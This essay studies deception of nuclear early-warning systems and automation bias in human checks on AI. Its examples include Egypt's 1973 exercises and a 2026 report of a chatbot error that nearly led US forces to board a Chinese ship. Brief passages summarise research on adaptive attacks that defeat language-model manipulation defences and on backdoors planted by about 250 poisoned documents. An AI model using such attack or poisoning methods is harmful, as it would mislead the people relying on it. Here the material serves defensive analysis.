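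Hayes doubts that the American system, which still focuses on ballistic missiles, can reliably warn of cruise missiles and drones. Some weapons that start with a hot rocket launch are also hard to confirm in time. The Space Review describes American fears of a Soviet weapon that would travel partway around the Earth in orbit. Radar might not have detected it until about five minutes before impact.

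Even two good sensors could not determine what a cruise missile is carrying. Richter and Tom cite a Chinese expert who argued that once a Tomahawk is in the air, it is virtually impossible to tell whether its warhead is nuclear. They think China wants to detect cruise missiles and stealth aircraft mainly to shoot them down, not to trigger nuclear retaliation. That is the safer use of weak evidence, because mistakenly firing an interceptor does far less harm than mistakenly launching a nuclear missile.

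An explosion may be the most reliable confirmation for nuclear retaliation against such weapons. The United States has sensors that detect nuclear explosions, mostly on its GPS satellites. In his analysis of the 2011 instruction, Hayes notes that these sensors can confirm nuclear use, so the warning system does not rely on launch detection alone. Their confirmation comes too late for launch on warning. In *On the Precipice*, Hays warns that efforts to modernise them have lagged behind the rest of the system.

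## Deception by an adversary

Two sensors that almost never fail together in peacetime may fail together in war, because an enemy can set out to fool both. Signal detection theory doesn't account for this, because it assumes that the distributions of sensor readings for attacks and harmless events are fixed. That assumption is reasonable for clouds, which reflect sunlight the same way wherever a country sets its alarm threshold, but an opponent can try to work out the threshold and then change what the sensors detect.

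### Four aims

An opponent may want to hide a real attack, fake one, or cause so many false alarms that people stop responding. A third party may also want to provoke two other countries into fighting each other.

Hiding an attack lowers the hit rate. In the earlier example with d' = 4, a system that catches 61% of attacks would catch only 23% if concealment moved the attack curve one standard deviation closer to the harmless one. The false-alarm rate would stay the same, so operators could not detect the drop from the system's daily record. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, recounts that before the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor, Japan's fleet kept radio silence while land stations sent false traffic. Edward Layton, an American intelligence officer, assumed that the aircraft carriers were still in home waters.

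Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor gave the study of surprise attack its basic terms, "signals" for information that points to a real attack and "noise" for information that does not. *The Yom Kippur War* (Segal, Ahn and Jalota, 2012) summarises her explanation that people confuse the two because they look for information that supports what they already expect. If an attack seems improbable, they dismiss signs of it as noise. A deceiver can exploit this by supplying noise that fits the victim's expectations.

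An adversary can raise the false-alarm rate by faking an attack. A direct enemy has little reason to fake a nuclear attack on a country that might respond with real missiles, but pretending to prepare for a conventional war is safer and may win concessions. Egyptian president Anwar Sadat threatened war many times in the two years before he went to war in 1973. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) considers it reasonable that analysts saw his threats as a negotiating tactic.

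Repeated false alarms can produce the cry-wolf effect, in which people stop responding to alarms. An adversary can cause this deliberately by faking attacks. The fakes need to fool people only briefly, because the effect depends on people learning that each alarm was false.

A third party has the strongest motive to fake a nuclear attack convincingly, since the retaliation would fall on someone else. According to Segal and colleagues, the political scientist Robert Jervis proposed that people see the behaviour of others as more centralised and coordinated than it is. A leader with that bias would be quick to blame the main rival for an outsider's act. In 1982 Israel invaded Lebanon to fight the Palestinian movement there after what Brookings' *Enigma* calls an Iraqi terror attack on the Israeli ambassador in London. The attack is a weak example of provocation by a third party, because Israel's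 defence minister already favoured the war and the attackers may not have wanted it.

### Egypt's exercises before October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973, Yom Kippur. Roughly 80% of Israel's army were reservists, and Israel planned on having at least two days' warning to call them up. Egypt could therefore leave its army in plain sight, as long as it kept Israel from reacting until it was too late to mobilise.

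Copple writes that Egypt held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal from the late 1960s to get Israeli intelligence used to a regular surge of troops. Egypt held large drills in 1971, 1972 and May 1973. Ginsburg reports in *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures* that Eli Zeira, the head of Israeli military intelligence, later told the official inquiry that an officer assessing massed troops "for the fourth time" takes them as a sign of a drill.

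Bayes' theorem partly supports him. Suppose the chance of an attack in a given autumn was 5%, and that Egypt would certainly mass its troops before attacking. If it massed them in only one in 20 of the autumns when it didn't attack, seeing them massed would have a likelihood ratio of 20 and would raise the chance of attack to about 51%. If it massed them every autumn, the ratio would be 1 and the chance would stay at 5%. The exercises had made the most visible sign of war nearly worthless as evidence, even for an analyst who reasoned perfectly.

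But the Agranat Commission (1974) found that the deployment along the two fronts in October 1973 was unprecedented in size. Brookings reports that Syria had 850 tanks near the front, compared with 250 during the war scare in May, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from two. On 5 October the Soviet Union began flying the families of its diplomats and advisers out of both countries, which made no sense if Egypt was only holding an exercise. If these differences from the earlier build-ups were together ten times as likely before an attack as during a drill, the 5% probability of attack should have risen to about 34%.

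Israeli military intelligence still rated the probability of war as low, and even "lower than low". David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, testified that in the army's terminology slim chances meant "will not happen", according to Ynetnews' *Ex-IDF chief's testimony reveals truth hidden from public*.

Egypt also planted evidence of peace. Two days before the attack, it announced that it was sending 20,000 reservists home. Segal and colleagues describe a newspaper item, printed on Sadat's order, about a list for officers who wanted to go on pilgrimage. Brookings cites an Israeli survey of 4,000 captured Egyptian soldiers, in which only one had known on 3 October that war would begin on the 6th, and 95% had found out on the morning of the 6th. Software that read thousands more intercepted messages from ordinary soldiers would have found more support for the cover story, because the soldiers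 believed it.

In the usual account, a false alarm in the spring had also made Israel reluctant to react. In April a highly placed Egyptian source warned that war would start in mid-May. The army called up some reservists, and Elazar began a programme to improve readiness that went over budget by 60 million in Israeli currency. No war came. On 3 October the head of intelligence research reminded the prime minister, Golda Meir, that his department had been right in May.

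*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) disputes part of this story, arguing from the minutes of government and army meetings that Israel's leaders did not think war was imminent in May and that the call-up was for the Independence Day parade. If so, the spring alarm cost Israel less than people later remembered. The research chief could still use it as an argument in October, so it probably did some harm. The May exercise also helped Egypt militarily because, as Brookings notes, much of its artillery and bridging equipment stayed near the canal afterwards, which left less to notice in the autumn.

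Deception explains only part of the failure. Israeli intelligence held to what the commission called "the conception", the belief that Egypt would not fight until its air force could strike deep into Israel. Sadat had shared that view, according to the same Egyptian source, but he changed his mind. Zeira also left some of Israel's best listening devices switched off. Ginsburg reports that the officer who wanted to use them told the commission he had asked two or three times a day from Sunday to Thursday. They first came on around midnight on Friday, 14 hours before the attack.

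The commission thought Elazar should have recommended a partial mobilisation at the start of that week, to keep Israel's forces in proportion to the armies facing them. This would have been a response to the enemy's visible capabilities rather than its hidden intentions. Copple similarly wants military plans that start from ambiguous warning, since unambiguous warning may never arrive.

If a country always prepares for the worst case, an enemy can make it mobilise at will. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Betts argued that ambiguous evidence rules out certainty and that many sources of error are dilemmas without a cure. Worst-case preparation is one of the remedies he judged either impractical or a mixed blessing. Elazar told the commission that an army on constant high alert has less to spend on growing stronger, and may be weaker when war comes.

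### How the defender's threshold changes the attacker's choice

A simple game shows how an enemy's choices depend on the defender's policy. The enemy has moved troops to the border and can either attack or go home. Both plans look the same to the defender, who must decide whether to mobilise without knowing which one the enemy has chosen. The payoffs below are invented, and the defender's payoffs leave out the damage an attack would do even to a mobilised army.

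| | Defender mobilises | Defender waits |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy attacks | Enemy −2, defender −1 | Enemy +1, defender −10 |
| Enemy goes home | Enemy 0, defender −1 | Enemy 0, defender 0 |

If the defender mobilises with probability m, attacking gives the enemy an average gain of (1 − m) − 2m, or 1 − 3m. Attacking is therefore worthwhile only if m is below one-third. If the enemy attacks with probability p, the defender loses 10p on average by waiting and 1 by mobilising, so mobilising is better only if p is above 10%. By that standard, a 5% chance of attack in 1973 would not have justified mobilisation, but a 34% chance would easily have done so.

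If a defender always mobilises, the enemy will never attack, so every mobilisation will look like a false alarm and the government will be tempted to save the money. The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails* points out that a leader who acts on a warning that does not come true also suffers visible political damage, such as a reputation for having "cried wolf". But once the defender stops mobilising, attacking becomes the enemy's best choice.

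In the only stable outcome, the defender mobilises one time in three and the enemy attacks one time in ten. Nine out of ten mobilisations are then false alarms, although neither side has made a mistake. The 10% base rate comes from the cost of mobilising compared with the losses from a surprise attack, and it could not be worked out from records of past wars. If mobilising cost half as much, the base rate would fall to 5%.

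The alarm threshold has the same effect. The earlier system with d' = 4 could be one whose alarm triggers mobilisation. If its designers assume that one case in a million is an attack, and treat a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad, the best threshold catches only 7% of attacks. An enemy that knew this and had the payoffs in the table would attack, so the base rate would not stay at one in a million. If the threshold were low enough to catch 61% of attacks, the enemy would no longer be better off attacking.

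A low threshold makes feints more effective. Suppose the system judges one case a week. At the threshold that catches 61% of attacks, it would raise a false alarm by chance about once in 200 years, but an enemy who staged ten perfect feints a year would cause about six false alarms a year. A perfect feint passes any threshold as often as a real attack does, so raising the threshold would not make the remaining alarms more likely to be attacks rather than feints. Distinguishing the two requires evidence that is hard to fake.

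Real governments do not make these choices at random, and they often misjudge the other side's payoffs. Israeli and American analysts doubted that Egypt would start a war it expected to lose, but Sadat wanted a political result, which he could get without a military victory. An American estimate from May 1973, which the CIA reprints, came close to this explanation, stating that if Egypt attacked, it would do so "in spite of the military consequences".

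For nuclear war, the most important number in the table is the enemy's gain from surprise. If enough of the defender's weapons would survive to retaliate, the +1 becomes a large negative number, and the enemy would not gain by attacking at any threshold. A country that fears its weapons would not survive lacks that protection, and an opponent can more easily frighten it with false alarms.

### Learning from a peace the enemy has staged

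Software trained on Egypt's drills of 1971, 1972 and May 1973 would have had three examples of massed troops, all labeled "harmless". It could easily have produced the same conclusion as Zeira, with a confidence score. Egypt could have corrupted the training data without breaking into a computer, by marching soldiers to the canal and back.

Tuning the alarm threshold in peacetime makes deception easier. If engineers raise the threshold until false alarms in quiet years become tolerable, an opponent can push it higher by holding more exercises, and the system's calibration would still look excellent until the opponent attacked.

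In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) calls the difference between peacetime and crisis data a key challenge for AI in nuclear decisions. An intelligent enemy widens that difference by choosing a form of attack that the data do not contain. According to Copple, Egypt's military doctrine called for opening a war by bombing enemy airfields, so Israeli intelligence watched Egypt's air bases. Egypt instead planned a ground assault across the Suez Canal.

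Human experts have the same weakness, because long experience of an opponent's routine becomes a handicap when the opponent abandons it. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2007) quotes a later book in which Betts observes that experts usually predict better than people who know less, except in unusual situations.

Designers can partly address this by training software to measure how each exercise differs from earlier ones and to keep counting equipment that stays at the front after the exercise ends. They can also have testers play an enemy who knows the threshold and tries to evade it, because testing on recorded data alone doesn't show how the system performs against an opponent who reacts to it.

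### Manipulated inputs and fabricated media

AI also gives a deceiver new targets. Researchers have known for more than a decade that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, even when a person would notice nothing wrong. High accuracy on ordinary images doesn't protect against this, because the deceiver looks for the rare inputs on which the software fails. Classifiers that read other kinds of sensor data can fail in the same way, although altering what a distant sensor receives is harder than editing a stored picture.

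Language models have a similar problem with misleading text. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions tested 12 published defences against manipulation, using attacks that adapted to each defence. More than 90% of the attacks succeeded against most of the defences. Earlier tests, which mainly used attacks that did not adapt, had found success rates near zero for most of them. A warning agency that tests its software only on known tricks could likewise underestimate how often new ones would succeed.

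Corrupted training data can plant a fault that stays hidden until something triggers it. In October 2025, Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 corrupted documents were enough to do this, whether the model had 600 million parameters or 13 billion. Those models were far smaller than today's leading ones, and the fault only made them produce gibberish. An outsider would find it hard to slip anything into classified sensor archives, so the finding matters more for the slower task of judging an enemy's intentions, where analysts may use commercial models trained on public text.

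Shanahan expects adversaries to exploit AI in a crisis. They might fake audio or video of a leader's statement, or use language models to write disinformation aimed at the indicators that warning analysts follow. He also warns that the effects of a manipulated input could spread between connected systems.

Fabricated media have already appeared in a conflict between nuclear-armed states. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a fake video seemed to show a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft, and some Indian news outlets reported it as real. Nothing suggests that the video affected either country's nuclear forces. Its most likely effect was on public opinion, which can make it harder for a government to back down.

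One fake can also look like several independent sources. Suppose a false statement in a video reaches an analyst through a news report, an intercepted conversation and an AI-written summary, each of which would have a likelihood ratio of 10 if considered alone. Treating them as independent would multiply the odds of an attack by 1,000. Since all three repeat the same video, the odds should be multiplied by at most 10, and by much less if the video may be fake.

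### Why deceiving a warning system is hard

Faking a missile attack on a country with dual phenomenology is much harder than faking a video. The deceiver would have to produce the heat of a launch in view of a satellite and, minutes later, a radar echo on a matching path. The simplest way to do both is to launch a real rocket, which would usually show where it came from. Breaking into the computers that combine or display the data might be easier. In 1979, a direct check of the sensors showed that an attack displayed at NORAD was false. The same check would expose an intruder's false display unless the intruder had also gained access to the sensor data.

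Deception is easier in the slower task, but a real war requires preparations that an exercise does not. Copple counts the field hospitals Russia set up near the Ukrainian border in February 2022 as one of the last signs of the coming invasion. American and British intelligence had warned of the invasion three months ahead, but the French and German governments were still surprised because they did not believe Vladimir Putin was serious.

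AI could help expose a cover story like Egypt's by comparing the current exercise with every earlier one, counting vehicles in satellite images and checking whether reports from different sources share an origin. It would be as thorough on the fourth occasion as on the first, whereas human operators may respond less after repeated false alarms. In 1973, such software could have put the increase from 250 Syrian tanks to 850 at the top of a briefing, but it could not have made anyone abandon the conception.

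Software that detects fake media also has a base-rate problem, which makes it less reliable. Suppose one message in 1,000 is fake, and a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine messages. Only about 9% of the messages it flags will be fake. In a crisis, one of the genuine messages it flags might be an offer from the enemy's leader to stand down. Officials should therefore respond to a flag by calling the other government over a direct line, rather than ignoring the message.

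Hardly any public evidence shows how well real warning systems resist deception. Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, writes that the major powers' nuclear command systems increasingly use AI, but no government has published tests of how such software performs against an opponent trying to fool it. The studies of manipulated models used commercial or experimental systems, and anyone who knows the results for a real warning system has good reason to keep them secret.

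The historical record is also a biased sample of deception attempts. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, draws on Betts for the claim that accurate signals are always available before a major intelligence failure. This is easy to see afterwards, when everyone knows which signals to look for. Pearl Harbor and the 1973 war are famous because the surprise worked, while an enemy who abandons a planned attack because its cover story failed may leave no public record. We can therefore use the known cases to study how deception succeeds, but not to estimate how often it does.

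## Automation bias and the human check

Governments usually respond to concerns that warning software might fail, or that an enemy might fool it, by promising that a person will check its output. The check only helps if that person can catch the software's errors. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking the evidence, makes this less likely, even when the check is still formally required.

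*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as reporting an attack because the software flagged one, even though the radar shows nothing. An error of omission is failing to act because the software raised no alert.

### Bias, justified trust and disbelief

Relying on a machine is a bias only when the operator trusts it more than its record justifies or ignores evidence against it. If software classifies missile tracks correctly more often than a crew does, a crew that usually defers to it will make fewer mistakes.

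Complacency is a lapse of attention in which an operator assumes the software is working and stops looking at the raw data. It often leads to automation bias, but operators can also look at the raw data, see that it contradicts the software's output, and accept the output anyway.

In algorithm aversion, people reject an algorithm's advice when they have good reason to accept it. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own judgement. The Navy's investigation broadly supports their account. The ship's recorded data showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending.

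The cry-wolf effect is also a kind of disbelief, but people learn it from experience with false alarms. The same crew can show both the cry-wolf effect and automation bias. Operators who dismiss hundreds of routine alerts a month may still accept an unusual one without question because the software rates it at 97%.

### How advice moves the operator's threshold

An operator with separate evidence, such as a radar display, needs a threshold for that evidence too, and should adjust it based on the software's output. Suppose the software catches 99% of attacks and flags one harmless case in 1,000, so its alarm has a likelihood ratio of 990. If one case in a million is an attack, an operator who wants at least even odds before confirming an alarm should require radar evidence with a ratio of about 1,000. Radar evidence alone would need a ratio of about a million, so the operator is justified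 in trusting the alarm enough to lower the requirement this far.

Now suppose a second operator hears that the software is "99% accurate" and concludes that the alarm is 99% likely to be real. This operator will confirm the alarm unless the radar reading is at least 99 times more probable without an attack than with one. That threshold is about 100,000 times too low. With an excellent radar (d' = 4, as in the earlier examples), the first operator would confirm about one false alarm in 10,000 and the second about one in five.

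Some operators accept the alarm without looking at the separate evidence. They then repeat the machine's errors, much as a shared cause can produce false readings in two sensors at once. Suppose the software raises one serious false alarm a year, and a careful operator confirms 95% of real alarms and 1% of false ones. The table shows the effect of accepting some alarms unchecked.

| Alarms accepted unchecked | How often the operator confirms a false alarm | Likelihood ratio of the operator's confirmation |
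|---|---|---|
| None | Once in 100 years | 95 |
| 5% | Once in 17 years | 16 |
| 20% | Once in 5 years | 4.6 |
| 65% | Once in 18 months | 1.5 |

In the bottom row, the operator's confirmation adds almost no evidence that the alarm is real. But a leader will probably find the alarm more convincing after hearing that an officer has confirmed it.

### Experiments with pilots, doctors and students

The rate of 65% comes from a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Students worked on a simple flight simulator, some of them with an aid that announced events they had to respond to. The researchers told them that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, while students without it responded to the same events 97% of the time. When the aid gave an instruction that the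 gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

Airline pilots did no better in an earlier simulator study by the same group. All 21 pilots who received a false warning of an engine fire shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed no fire. About two-thirds later remembered at least one supporting sign that had not been there. An officer who reports that "the other sensors agreed" could be making the same mistake, so a warning centre should record what each sensor showed when the officer decided.

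Imperfect aids can still be useful. In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined 20 studies and found that an aid improved performance if it was right more than about 70% of the time. Below that, people did worse than with no aid. People depended on the aid more when they were busy.

The 70% figure does not apply directly to nuclear attack warning, where software can classify nearly every case correctly and still be wrong about most of the few that reach a commander.

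In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
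|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

Long experience roughly doubled the chance of resisting a wrong suggestion, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time. Nobody read the images without suggestions, so some of the difference may come from harder images, though these are unlikely to explain a drop of 60 points among the least experienced.

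Better software can make this problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose new software cuts serious false alarms by 80%, from one a year to one every five years. If the careful operator in the earlier example begins to accept 10% of alarms unchecked, the operator will confirm a false alarm about once every 46 years instead of once every 100. Accepting 4% unchecked would cancel the improvement.

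### Judgements about national security

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final version in *International Studies Quarterly*, 2024) reports the largest experiment on military decisions, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from a human analyst or an algorithm, and could then change their answers.

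People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they have. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser's competence also affected reliance. The pattern across knowledge levels suggests that a few hours' introduction to a new warning tool could leave officers more prone to overreliance than no introduction, although a survey that compares different people can't prove that.

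Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a fair substitute for the junior personnel who do this kind of work. To test that assumption, they and Laura Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and adjusted their trust better to the quality of the advice.

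That is encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove West Point's teaching made the difference. Only 45% of the cadets they contacted completed the survey, and those cadets may have been the more conscientious ones. The public had answered roughly two or more years earlier, when fewer people had used a chatbot and seen it make things up. A 12-minute survey is also very different from a night shift at a warning centre.

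A smaller survey experiment used a scenario closer to nuclear warning. Its 113 participants judged five imaginary crises with North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators and a time limit of 105 seconds. In the last crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but a supposed AI system put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended striking first. Of the participants who had seen the system be right in all four earlier crises, 31% launched a strike, compared with 9% of those who had seen it make one glaring error and 9% of those who had no AI advice.

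The system used the same 25 indicators that the participants could read, so its warning gave them no new data. But the groups were small, and the difference between their results amounts to about eight people. Most participants had no relevant expertise. The experiment also included no human adviser for comparison, and participants might have followed a confident colonel just as readily.

### Language models as advisers

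Unlike a warning light, a language model gives fluent reasons for its answers. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School studied how this affects people in early 2026, using 1,372 participants and reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set to be wrong on some puzzles. In the first experiment, accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Consulting it also made people more confident, even when it led them to a wrong answer.

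Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". The rise in confidence suggests that many people who accepted a wrong answer had not noticed the error, although Defense One (2026) reports that users relied on the AI "even when they know it's wrong". Unnoticed errors are harder to fix, because urging people to speak up does not help those who have no doubts.

An analyst who suspects that an enemy is preparing for war and asks a chatbot for relevant reports could receive accurate but one-sided evidence. In a Princeton study from February 2026, 557 participants tried to discover a hidden rule for number sequences by proposing guesses and receiving examples. An ordinary chatbot tended to supply examples that fitted the participant's current guess. Participants who instead received random examples of the real rule discovered it about five times as often.

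In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, doctors trained in AI still did worse when a model gave them wrong advice. All 44 had completed 20 hours of instruction, including how to evaluate a model's answers critically. Half then received correct advice from ChatGPT-4o on six medical cases, and half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The first group scored 85% and the second 73%. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have reduced the effect of the errors. Current models make fewer errors than GPT-4o did, but Lyell and Coiera's review gives reason to expect that users will check them less.

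### When people stop responding

The best-known experiment on the cry-wolf effect suggests that people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are real. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton gave students alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time while they worked on another task. About 90% of the students responded at roughly those rates. If warning crews did the same when one alarm in 1,000 was real, they would ignore about 999 of every 1,000 alarms. But the experiment did not test alarms that unreliable, and the students had little to lose by ignoring an alarm.

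Evidence from real work is more reassuring. In 2009 Wickens and colleagues examined 495 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of possible collisions. Of these, 45% were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts showed no sign of ignoring true ones or reacting more slowly. Controllers could see the traffic without the alerts and had often redirected the aircraft before one sounded.

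The American record from June 1980 also shows no cry-wolf effect. Bomber crews started their engines for the second false warning just as they had for the first, though standing orders gave them little choice. The effect is more likely to appear with routine tracks, since operators working alone and without such orders dismiss many of them.

People are also more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even when no alarm is involved. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. In signal-detection terms, people who rarely find a target raise their threshold for reporting one. An officer may therefore be too willing to believe a machine's high-confidence warning and too reluctant to report something that only the officer has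 seen.

### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN in September 2026, describes how an AI tool's error nearly led to an armed confrontation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) write that a report circulated across the American military that spring, during the war with Iran, stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

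The report began with information from Special Operations Command Pacific, a headquarters in Hawaii, about the ship's cargo manifest. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

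The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that commanders treated the report as accurate. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked more closely at the report, found that a chatbot had produced its central claim, and called off the operation.

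The uncertainty disappeared in stages. A manifest may be vague or incomplete, so the chatbot's reading of it was at best an inference. The analyst appears to have accepted that inference as a finding without other evidence of what was on board. Automation bias most likely entered here, although nobody has published what the analyst saw or checked. The second use of AI then apparently made the finding look like a conventional intelligence report by giving it a familiar format, as Schuler (2026) points out in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*.

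The commanders made a different kind of mistake. They trusted the report because of its format, which normally means that a trained analyst has weighed the sources. They apparently did not know that AI was involved, so they cannot have trusted the report because a machine wrote it, and teaching them about automation bias would not have helped. A label disclosing the use of AI might have helped, as might a list of the evidence behind the claim about the cargo.

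The base rate also limits how far the chatbot's answer could be trusted without confirmation. If only one suspect ship in 1,000 carries nuclear components, and the chatbot wrongly flags just 1% of the others, most of its reports of such components will be wrong. The real figures are unknown, and the analyst may have had good reasons to suspect this ship. Even so, the unconfirmed answer was a much stronger reason to ask for more intelligence than to board the ship.

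The operation stopped because officials asked how someone had arrived at the claim and had time to ask. A ship takes days to cross a sea, and the United States chose when to board it. However, the check came very late, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that any procedure required it. The report would have passed if officials had only confirmed that it was genuine and properly formatted.

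The story relies on four unnamed people. Only two of them described the preparations to board, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The many outlets that repeated the story added no independent confirmation and introduced small errors. For example, The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says an analyst discovered the problem, while CNN says officials did.

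A Pentagon official neither confirmed nor denied the account, refusing to discuss the case but stressing the department's commitment to "rigorous verification" of intelligence, according to Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026). The account is detailed, plausible and consistent with the experimental results. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. A boarding would have caused a serious dispute with China, but many such disputes end without fighting.

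### Does a human in the loop solve the problem?

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two countries' first joint commitment to that principle. The statement is valuable because it rejects a system that could launch by itself, and because each government can quote it back to the other. But it is one sentence in the leaders' accounts of a meeting, it is not legally binding, and neither country can inspect the other's compliance.

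The promise also covers only the last step, so a president who launched missiles because of a briefing based on a chatbot's error would have kept it. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 goes further and requires a human in the loop for actions "critical to informing and executing" the President's nuclear decisions, which on a natural reading includes warning and intelligence. The ship case meets even this standard, since a human analyst asked the question, read the answer and sent the report, and human commanders acted on it. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, also points out that the language model misled people while under direct human supervision.

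People stopped every one of these errors, which is a strong reason to keep them in the chain. American officers rejected the false attack warnings of 1979 and 1980, Petrov rejected the one in 1983, and officials called off the boarding in 2026. However, the American officers had sensor data that the fault had not affected, and the officials in 2026 could examine the original intelligence. Their decisions don't show what people would do if they had only the machine's conclusion.

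Adding a person to an AI system does not reliably improve decisions. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better.

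That result does less damage to the case for human control of nuclear weapons than it appears to, because average accuracy is the wrong measure. If software cannot launch anything and a person can only refuse a launch, adding the person can never cause more mistaken launches than the software would have caused alone. A country whose forces would survive an attack can accept some extra missed attacks. The danger is that governments treat the person as a strong safeguard and relax the others. At the 65% rate in the earlier table, a government that replaced radar confirmation with an officer's approval would lose much more protection than it gained.

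### What a person needs in order to say no

A human check depends most on evidence separate from the machine's. A person who sees only the machine's verdict can reject it on a hunch, but can't tell a good verdict from a bad one. Evidence from the same source does not help much either. People interviewed by CNN said that American forces hit a school in the war with Iran after Central Command used outdated intelligence to set the target. Military Times reports that whether a human verified the target became a central question in the inquiries. If verification meant checking the coordinates against the same outdated database, a conscientious officer could have done it and found nothing wrong.

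The second requirement is time, and operators have far less of it with a missile in flight than with a ship. Officers who know how the software works and how it has failed before can use that time to check for the most likely errors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn trace the accidents partly to errors in the automated identification system and partly to an established practice of relying on its automatic settings. An operator who overruled the system would have had to depart from the unit's normal practice.

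People also need to know that doubt will not damage their careers. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him over his paperwork, which does not encourage other officers to question the computer. Officers in a warning centre already have more reason to pass on an alarm than to suppress it, because passing on a false alarm follows procedure, while suppressing a real one is a historic mistake. A better rule would let officers report their doubts along with an alarm, so that they could pass it on without pretending to believe it.

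### Remedies and the evidence for them

Warning people about automation bias is the simplest remedy, but it only partly works. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that such training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. They also found that two-person crews were no better than individuals at avoiding either kind of error. This weakens the case for relying on a second officer who looks at the same screen, but not for one who looks at different evidence.

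Accountability can help, depending on what people are accountable for. In another experiment from 2000, students made fewer errors when Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told them they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Students who had to justify other parts of the task did not improve. A warning centre that judges its crews mainly on how fast they report should therefore expect more automation bias.

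Having the software explain its recommendations is a popular proposal for reducing automation bias, but the results have been disappointing. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The effect may be stronger with current language models, which can write a persuasive case for almost any conclusion.

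Asking people to decide before they see the advice has better support. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs like this, which make people think before or while they use advice, reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. Participants disliked the designs that worked best. In the successful Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists also looked at each image first without the AI's marks, but the trial did not test that feature separately. In missile warning, the radar officer would record a judgement before seeing the satellite software's assessment. This would take only a few seconds and would produce a record of how often the two assessments differ.

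Practice with failures is promising but less well tested. In the North Korea experiment, one glaring error removed the effect of the AI's advice, though only minutes passed between the error and the test. Airports already mix fake images of weapons in with real luggage, partly to keep security staff from expecting every bag to be harmless. Warning crews could similarly practise on simulated false alarms and attacks, some with wrong advice from the software. As with fault injection, this would require separate equipment.

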